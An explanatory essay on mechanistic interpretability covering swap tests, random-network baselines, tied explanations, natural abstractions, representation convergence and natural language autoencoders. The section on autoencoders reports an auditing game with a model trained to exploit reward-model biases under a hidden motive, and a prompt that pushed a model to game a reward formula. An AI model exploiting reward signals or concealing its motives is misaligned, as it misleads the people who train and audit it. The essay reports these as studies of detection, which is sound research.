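Both can pass every swap test using nothing more than a rotation of the hidden layer. The first researcher rotates it so that one coordinate is proportional to $x+y$ and another to $x-y$, and swaps only the $x+y$ coordinate. The second does the same with $y$ and $z$. With $(1,2,3)$ as the base and $(3,1,0)$ as the source, they get:

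| Account | Value swapped in | Hidden layer afterwards | Network's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $x$ and $y$, then $z$ | $x+y=4$ | $(1.5,\ 2.5,\ 3)$ | 7 | $4+3=7$ |
| Add $y$ and $z$, then $x$ | $y+z=1$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 2 | $1+1=2$ |

The same thing happens with any other base and source, so both accounts score 100%. Yet the network never adds two of the numbers before the third. Each account is right about what its swaps will do, and it becomes false only if someone reads it as the order in which the network works. (The capped adder from earlier was less ambiguous because its hidden unit had already merged $x$ and $y$, so no map could recover $y+z$ from that layer.)

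### Moving the complexity into the map

Allowing only rotations is a fairly tight restriction on how a researcher may translate activations into an account's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without any restriction, if a network does a task correctly, every algorithm for that task is a perfect abstraction of it under interchange interventions, given some fairly mild conditions. The two most important are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible output. The layers also need enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare.

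The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since no layer loses information, each hidden state reached in normal use comes from exactly one input. The builder can therefore identify the input from the hidden state, work out the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in one coordinate. The other coordinates hold whatever later steps need. To turn the altered coordinates back into activations after a swap, the builder works out what the algorithm would output and chooses activations that make the network output the same thing. The network then agrees with the algorithm because the map already contains the algorithm's answer.

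The explanation can stay one line long while the map contains the entire calculation. The bits of description length have then moved from the explanation to the map, and a score that excludes the map omits them.

Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps to test whether such maps can be found in practice, since the proof shows only that they exist. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. The non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the network keeps its information. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

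Sutter and colleagues tested an account of how language models do the task from Asiaee's circuit tests, which is to name which of two people receives something. The account had a single intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the two names appeared and reappeared. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. With non-linear maps, the account scored 100% on untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do this task, so the skill must have come from the map.

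Two of their other results suggest that this problem can be detected. In the largest model, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that were absent from its training data, so it had probably memorised something about the familiar names. It did work on new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

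At the opposite extreme, anyone can get a perfect score just as easily by using a circuit as its own explanation and pairing each neuron with itself. Every intervention will match, but the explanation, like a printout of the weights, leaves out no detail. A score of 100% is therefore impressive only if the explanation is much simpler than the network and the map between them is simple too. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, build part of this requirement into their definitions. They always define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction because they find that ignoring the level leads to absurd conclusions about which algorithms are equivalent.

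### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

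The gap between trained and random models was noticeable for the smallest models but narrow for the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random noise. So the test can detect a complete lack of structure, but it barely distinguishes larger trained models from random ones.

The likely reason is that text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. Even in a random network, the word "papers" produces similar activations wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Many features of the random models responded to a single word like this, which makes them very easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, such as those about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over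 different words, and this measure separated trained models from random ones. They conclude that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, though the autoencoders may still have done so.

The descriptions of the random models' features may also be true. A feature labelled "papers" may respond to exactly that word, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the network had learned a concept of papers.

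### Comparing an explanation with chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that a few seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against null models, which are similar systems known to lack the mechanism in question. A researcher runs the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and calculates

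$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B+1}$$

If none of 100 copies matches the real network's score, $\hat{p}$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. With only 20 copies, it would be $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can change the conclusion. Linear probes on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer, far better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Where a layer did no better than its randomised copies, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the layer computed the information. The layer may still contain it, since much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives passing through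 random layers.

What the test can show depends on the null model. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block tests the contribution of that block. The test can only reveal that an explanation would also fit a network without the mechanism. It can't distinguish between two explanations that both beat chance. Both accounts of the three-number adder would beat chance, because a randomised network would hardly ever add three numbers correctly.

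### Allowing only simple maps

The most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations or other simple maps. This restriction blocks the construction in their proof, and their experiments give some reason to think it makes scores more meaningful.

The restriction doesn't always prevent ties, since a rotation was enough to produce the one in the adder. It can also make researchers miss variables that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, and a rotation may fail to isolate a variable stored that way. A low score would then reflect the limits of the map rather than an error in the account. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument years earlier about how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled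 it.

### Preferring the better explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose among them partly by other virtues, such as simplicity and unification (explaining many facts with a single account). Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply criteria of this kind to interpretability in a companion to their paper on explanation. They also argue that a network's behaviour has a single underlying explanation, made up of the network's own computations and representations, and that interpretability research should try to extract it.

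Simplicity settles some ties. "Add all three numbers at once" is shorter than either rival account of the adder, and it is the correct description. Unification also has some indirect support, because an account that has to fit more of what a network does has fewer competitors. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of perfect explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

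But simplicity can favour the wrong explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two hidden nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

| Circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Right when $A$ is forced to 1? | Right when $B$ is forced to 1? |
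|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | Yes | Yes | No |
| $B$ only | Yes | No | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits have perfect fidelity on ordinary inputs. A preference for small circuits eliminates the largest, which is the correct one, and can't choose between the other two, "$A$ only" and "$B$ only". Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike must rank those two circuits equally.

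A researcher can rule out the "$A$ only" circuit by forcing $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, because the output becomes 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Forcing $A$ to 1 rules out "$B$ only" in the same way. As long as some account fits every result, more experiments can only narrow the set of accounts that fit perfectly, so they are a more reliable remedy than a stronger preference for simplicity.

In this example, it is easy to see which two nodes to force. In a large network, a backup route might work only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. Some explanations will also remain tied no matter how many swaps researchers try. No swap of $x+y$ or $y+z$ will refute either account of the adder, because each account's predictions about its own swaps are correct.

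### Telling algorithms apart without naming them

Sun and Toneva try an easier problem: deciding whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, then check whether the variants' internal representations are as similar across the two networks as within each one. A score near 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

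To test the method, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built each algorithm into a transformer by hand and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate, so the networks could barely be told apart by their outputs. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores when compared with each other. Those with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, and only 0.01 with the counting networks. This is encouraging because it shows that the method can clearly distinguish algorithms inside networks whose outputs are nearly the same.

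The method is harder to justify for real language models. Sun and Toneva made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by changing components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had found for the task with two names. If several circuits fit equally well, as they did in the networks of Méloux and colleagues, the choice of circuit could affect which variants count as having the same algorithm. Still, the results mostly agreed with the earlier work, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

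### Accepting several accounts

Researchers can also accept that several explanations tie on fidelity. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants explanations for prediction and control may not need a unique one.

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the experiments so far can't tell apart, and that how narrow the class has to be depends on the task. Steering a model towards a concept may only require finding the right group of directions, but editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual direction. The class also depends on the available tools. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

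A tie is harmless if every account in the class leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Either account of the adder, for example, will do for predicting its outputs. But suppose the two-node network's output is a dangerous behaviour, and a safety team believes the "$A$ only" account. The team deletes $A$, and the behaviour continues because of $B$. The account fit every ordinary input perfectly but didn't help the team stop the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class in such cases, which here means reporting that either node may be enough to produce the behaviour.

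Joshi and colleagues raise a similar problem for the pragmatists. Success on a proxy task is evidence of success at the real goal only if the task rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on the proxy task and still fail at the real goal.

Researchers don't always word their claims to allow for rival accounts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. A common example was a paper that had found a circuit and called it "the circuit". The figure is rough because it depends on how a reader interprets words like "encodes", but the safety team in the example needed to know about the difference between "a" and "the".

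## What a superintelligence could leave in and what it would still leave out

A person can't follow the 350,000 neurons that Kimi K3 might need for a single token, but a much more capable mind perhaps could. This suggests the best level of description depends on the reader. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this gives the reader too large a role. In their view, certain descriptions suit a system because of how it works, so any mind that studied it would have reason to use them.

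### Fitting a description to its reader

To bring in the reader, we can take the earlier trade-off between length and error and measure length relative to what the reader already knows:

$$\min_{g}\ \text{error}(f,g)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L(g\mid K)\le C$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is an explanation, $K$ is the reader's knowledge and $C$ is the number of bits the reader can take in. $L(g\mid K)$ is the number of bits needed to convey $g$ to someone who knows $K$.

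Both $K$ and $C$ can change the best account of the capped adder. Plain addition took 10 bits and the exact rule took 16, so a reader with room for 12 bits has to accept plain addition and its few errors. But if that reader already has a name for sums that stop at a ceiling, and can use it to describe the cap in 2 bits, the exact rule fits too.

Gauderis and colleagues hold an explanation's error fixed and minimise its length. They point out that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people. A more realistic measure would limit time as well as length, since a reader has to work out what an explanation implies.

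Psychologists estimate that a person can hold only about four items in working memory. How much fits into an item depends on what the person knows. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, mentions a study in which expert chess players could accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance. They did much worse when the same pieces were placed at random, although a beginner would find both boards equally hard.

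A reader with more capacity can take in more detail, so the best description for them is generally closer to individual neurons and weights. But a more abstract description can become better as the reader learns more, since someone who has learned the idea of a ceiling, for example, no longer needs a list of exceptions.

### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone uses them

Dennett's essay also offers a way to separate the network's contribution from the reader's. He describes a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, a shorter description gives the rule and the nine exceptions, with each exception taking about 10 bits. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, "whether or not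 anyone can concoct it".

By this test, the patterns in a network don't depend on who is looking. But several patterns can be real at once, and Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is the right one to use. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown has found some order in that noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but has to calculate much more.

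Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and can make 100 even-odds bets an hour, while Brown is right 95% of the time but can make only 40. Jones finishes each hour 50 bets ahead and Brown finishes 36 ahead, so Jones makes more money with the less accurate pattern. If each mistake cost ten times as much as a win paid, Jones would lose heavily and Brown would still come out ahead.

The network determines how accurate a description of a given length can be, but which description to use depends on the reader's knowledge, capacity and purposes. A superintelligence could choose from the same descriptions as people, plus many that are too long for people to consider.

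### A mind with no limits

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the future from them. Laplace's demon, as people now call it, could predict a network's outputs from the weights alone, without needing an interpretation.

Dennett illustrates this kind of prediction with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on, will stay as it is if exactly two are on, and will otherwise be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, and nothing is hidden, just as nothing in a network is hidden from someone who has the weights.

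In principle, a pattern of about 10 trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognised the chess program could guess its next move by thinking about chess, though the guess might be wrong. If they knew only the rule, they would have to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly $10^{18}$ updates. The demon could do this effortlessly, so it could predict every move without noticing that the cells were playing chess.

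Whether a superintelligence would be missing anything resembles a question Dennett (1981) faced about people in *True Believers*. He argued that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection involving Martians who can predict us from physics alone and never need to mention beliefs. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains the awkward result that a person would be a believer relative to us but not relative to the Martians.

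*The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's answer that the Martians "would be missing something perfectly objective". They might predict every finger movement and vibration of the vocal cords as a stockbroker orders some shares. But countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions were correct.

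Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1975 about a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, and a board with a round hole and a square hole, each 1 inch wide. The peg passes through the square hole, but its diagonal of about 1.33 inches keeps it out of the round one. Someone could in principle deduce this from the position of every particle. Putnam thought the deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the relevant facts in irrelevant ones. The relevant facts are that the peg and the board are rigid and that their shapes determine what fits. These facts explain the result equally well for wood and brass, which have very different particles.

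In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett notes that an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensations. He doubts that chemistry would reveal anything that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack, but the description "it wants food" groups them together.

These examples show that predicting every case is different from knowing what the cases have in common, but they don't show that an unlimited mind must lack the second kind of knowledge. The demon could simulate pegs of every material and shape, sort them by whether they fit, and find that the particles make no difference for rigid pegs of a given shape. It could do the same with a neural network by trying every possible change to the activations and recording which ones never affect the output. Geiger's group did something like this for its tiny equality network, and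 the demon could do it for any network.

The higher-level account wouldn't improve the demon's predictions, because they are already perfect. But it would show what could have been different without changing the result, which a single prediction doesn't. An unlimited mind could work this out too, but it would have to do the extra calculation.

### A vast but finite mind

A superintelligence would be a physical system with limits, even if those limits were far beyond ours. It could still work at a much lower level of abstraction than people can. If it could take in a million items at once, it could read the full list of neurons behind a token. It wouldn't need to merge features by hand or cut a graph to 55 nodes, so it could leave in much of what researchers now leave out for human readers.

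A superintelligence could find out what a network does with one prompt by running the network. An exact simulation takes about as much computation as the original, which for Kimi K3 involves 104 billion weights per token. A machine that did $10^{18}$ multiplications per second could process about 10 million tokens per second.

A superintelligence could not run a model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. At a million prompts per second, trying them all would take about $10^{44}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. To establish that no prompt produces a certain behaviour, a superintelligence would need a description that covers enormous numbers of prompts at once and ignores most of the differences between them.

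A superintelligence would face a stricter limit in studying itself. Suppose its memory holds $N$ bits. A complete running copy of its own state would also need $N$ bits, because the memory can be in $2^N$ different states and the copy must be different for each one. That would leave no memory for examining the copy. Lossless compression would help if much of the memory were repetitive, but it can't shrink every possible state.

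Time is a problem too. Each step of an exact, step-by-step copy takes the machine at least one step of its own, so the copy can't get ahead of the machine whose behaviour it is supposed to predict. A larger machine could run the copy faster, but it would then have the same difficulty with itself. (None of this stops a mind from knowing its own design. A short program can print its own source code.)

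### A mind that has to report to people

If a superintelligence has to explain a network to people, the limit of about four items applies again. It might be far better than we are at finding good short explanations, but it can't find one more accurate than the best explanation of that length. For the capped adder, plain addition is the best explanation that fits in 10 bits, unless the reader learns something that shortens the description of the cap.

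Conversation relaxes this limit somewhat. A person who can't take in a long explanation can ask a series of narrow questions, and each answer can be short and accurate. But the person has to know what to ask and rely on the superintelligence to mention important exceptions they didn't ask about.

Pafla and colleagues use a clinic to show what people often want from an explanation. Staff decide whether to send patients with chest pain for a fast heart review by adding up a score:

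| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Abnormal heart trace | 1 |
| Raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 1 |
| Age over 65 | 0.5 |
| Clear cause outside the heart | −1 |

Under a clinic's scoring system, a patient qualifies with 2 points. An older patient with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the score to 2.5, so everyone can see that the troponin result made the patient qualify. When the clinic switches to a chatbot and a doctor asks what would reverse its recommendation, the chatbot replies that the answer depends on the overall picture.

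A superintelligence that studied the chatbot might find that the reply was true, because the effect of troponin varied with hundreds of other details. It could then give the doctor a simple score that was sometimes wrong, or a long account nobody could use at a bedside. It could also say how often the score failed and for which patients, if those patients had something in common that the doctor could recognise.

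### Concepts that any mind might share

A superintelligence could more easily report to people if it already used many of the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that it might. He proposes that the physical world contains many systems whose effects on anything far away depend only on a short summary of their state, and that most of people's high-level concepts correspond to these systems.

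His standard example is a gas, which he discusses in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows. If each collision made an error ten times larger, an error of one part in $10^{20}$ would ruin the prediction after about 20 collisions. Soon the only useful facts left are those that collisions don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person because, unlike Laplace's demon, which knows the starting state exactly, none of them can measure it perfectly.

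Anyone with a neural network's weights is in the demon's position because they can repeat each run exactly, so the gas example gives no direct reason to expect to find a few natural quantities inside a network. The hypothesis is still relevant to interpretability because, if the world has natural summaries, a network trained to predict it may learn them, and people may recognise them there.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations, as we use temperature to explain the readings of two thermometers. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

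- **Mediation.** For someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither observation gives any further information about the other: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$: $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The bias of a die comes close to meeting both conditions. Two batches of 500 rolls will give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch by seeing the other.

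The main theorem concerns two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents, each of which must satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose two cards carry the same random letter, and each also carries its own random digit. Alice's latent is the letter. Bob might prefer a more elaborate latent, such as the letter together with the first card's digit, but his latent must still determine the letter, because the letter is the only thing that connects the cards. The theorem's converse also holds. Bob could use either whole card as his latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from his only if each card alone determines it.

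The result still approximately holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch nearly always reveals whether most flips in the first were heads, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

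The theorem guarantees that if a human concept is natural, it is recoverable from any superintelligence's concepts that meet the theorem's conditions. It doesn't guarantee the reverse, so the superintelligence may have further concepts that no combination of ours can express, like Bob's extra digit. The function from its concepts to ours could also be extremely hard to compute. The two minds also have to agree on how to divide the world into observations and on what to predict about them, which is a lot to assume about a mind very different from ours. And the guarantee doesn't apply when no natural latent exists, which is often the case.

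### Concepts that might be alien to us

Critics doubt that the concepts we care about most are natural in this sense. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" depend on how a particular kind of mind works, so an AI might have little use for them. Conversely, Dennett allows that creatures with other senses or interests could easily see patterns that we can't.

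Another commenter gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it doesn't freeze at −96°C instead. A simulation of the molecules can produce the right number, but a diagram of all the interactions would have arrows going everywhere, so no textbook prints one. The commenter suspects that our technical diagrams look tidy because people can't keep track of more. A superintelligence might be able to understand the untidy diagram.

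A reply suggests that ordinary rules of thumb could explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −108°C. If so, a superintelligence and a chemist might explain the approximate freezing point in the same way but differ on the last few degrees. That would fit the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error, with human concepts sufficient only up to a certain precision.

Wentworth doesn't claim to have settled this, and he lists several unsolved problems, including how a network represents what it learns about the world. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his programme, separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the proposal that redundant information is the right way to describe them mathematically. The hypothesis could be true even if the mathematics needed replacing.

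### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

Researchers can't yet compare human concepts with a superintelligence's, but they can compare the concepts of different neural networks. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

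Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture $i$, they found the $k=10$ pictures whose activations were most similar in an image model, and the 10 captions whose activations were most similar in a language model. They then counted how many of these neighbours matched:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

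Here $n$ is the number of pictures and each $N_k(i)$ is a set of neighbours. Better language models tended to score higher, but the scores were modest. One pair of models scored 0.135, which means they shared on average between one and two of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the other evidence for convergence came from model size. On several common measures, two unrelated networks look more alike if their layers are wider. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from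 measures that compare the whole arrangement of activations at once. Different models still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items did not match.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also challenged the agreement about neighbours. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image model might match a photo of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with others about the same make. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the fall wasn't just a flaw in the measure. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as each item's neighbours, agreement between text and images held steady as the collection grew.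 The models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

Later studies in 2026 narrowed the disagreement but didn't remove it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest set of links that would join all the items in each model. More capable models had more of these links in common, so the convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. The trend weakened as distances were required to match more closely. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models continue the original trend if the captions are clean and informative, whereas Koepke and colleagues had seen it level off on tests of reasoning.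 Both groups found much less agreement between text and images than between two models of the same kind. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the conflicting conclusions to different standards of similarity.

Models that represent a problem similarly may still reason about it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means identical, their activations had an average similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. Layer width inflates this measure, so the drop is more informative than the high starting figure. The drop suggests that a person who had learned one model's concepts could recognise many of them in another model and still not know how that model would use them.

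All of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made or chose, and the captions in the main tests were written for human readers. Some of what the networks share may therefore come from us rather than from the world. This makes the results moderately good evidence that a system trained on human data will share our broad categories. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that learned mostly from its own experiments, and alien concepts seem most likely in that kind of system.

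## What is gained and lost when an AI does the interpreting

AI systems already describe activations that people can't read. Since no superintelligence exists yet, these systems are the closest we have to a test of how much an interpretation depends on who does the interpreting. The most ambitious attempt so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate another model's activations into English.

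### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations at one layer and one token as input, in place of a word, and writes four or five short snippets about them. The reconstructor predicts the original activations from this text alone. A sparse autoencoder also encodes and reconstructs activations, but it uses dictionary entries instead of sentences.

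Training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The two then train together to reduce the average squared error between the original activations $h$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{h}$. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer generates descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to small errors more likely. The squared error doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style.

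Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Even at a score of 0.7, the typical error is about 55% ($\sqrt{0.3}$) of the error from guessing the average every time.

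The two parts could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers changed "rabbit", "habit" and "carrots" in the description to "mouse", "house" and "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor $R$ and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference:

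$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the edit worked about half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Replacing the activations outright with ones rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

Pushing towards "mouse" might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. (The original behaviour was fragile, and small changes to the prompt could remove it.)

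The method also did well in an auditing game, in which AI agents had to discover the motive behind a model's odd habits. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit the supposed biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, because the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

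Descriptions can even give a model information it couldn't work out from the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information, and what the descriptions add depends on the model reading them.

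### True themes and false details

Many of the descriptions' claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that 64% of those about its theme were right, compared with 28% of those about a named person or thing and 24% of those about a specific detail. The errors were usually related to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned, though it was from the right dynasty.

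*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text. This is an upper limit on the share that were false, since a claim about the model's own processing could be true without support in the text. Even so, another AI that saw only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

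A description can be false and still informative. In one example, a passage gives the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as "Di'Jonn Grizzell", but the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Someone who read only the description would learn that the passage reveals a person's real name, and perhaps roughly how that name ends, but would get the name wrong.

This loss of detail matters for following a model's reasoning. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether descriptions reveal the steps a model takes when it solves a maths problem without writing anything out. For autoencoders of open models, its answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

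### An interpreter that started from falsehoods

Further training doesn't reliably make the claims truer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

In August 2026, researchers tried an extreme version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one autoencoder in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in its warm-start descriptions false. Claude then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

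| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

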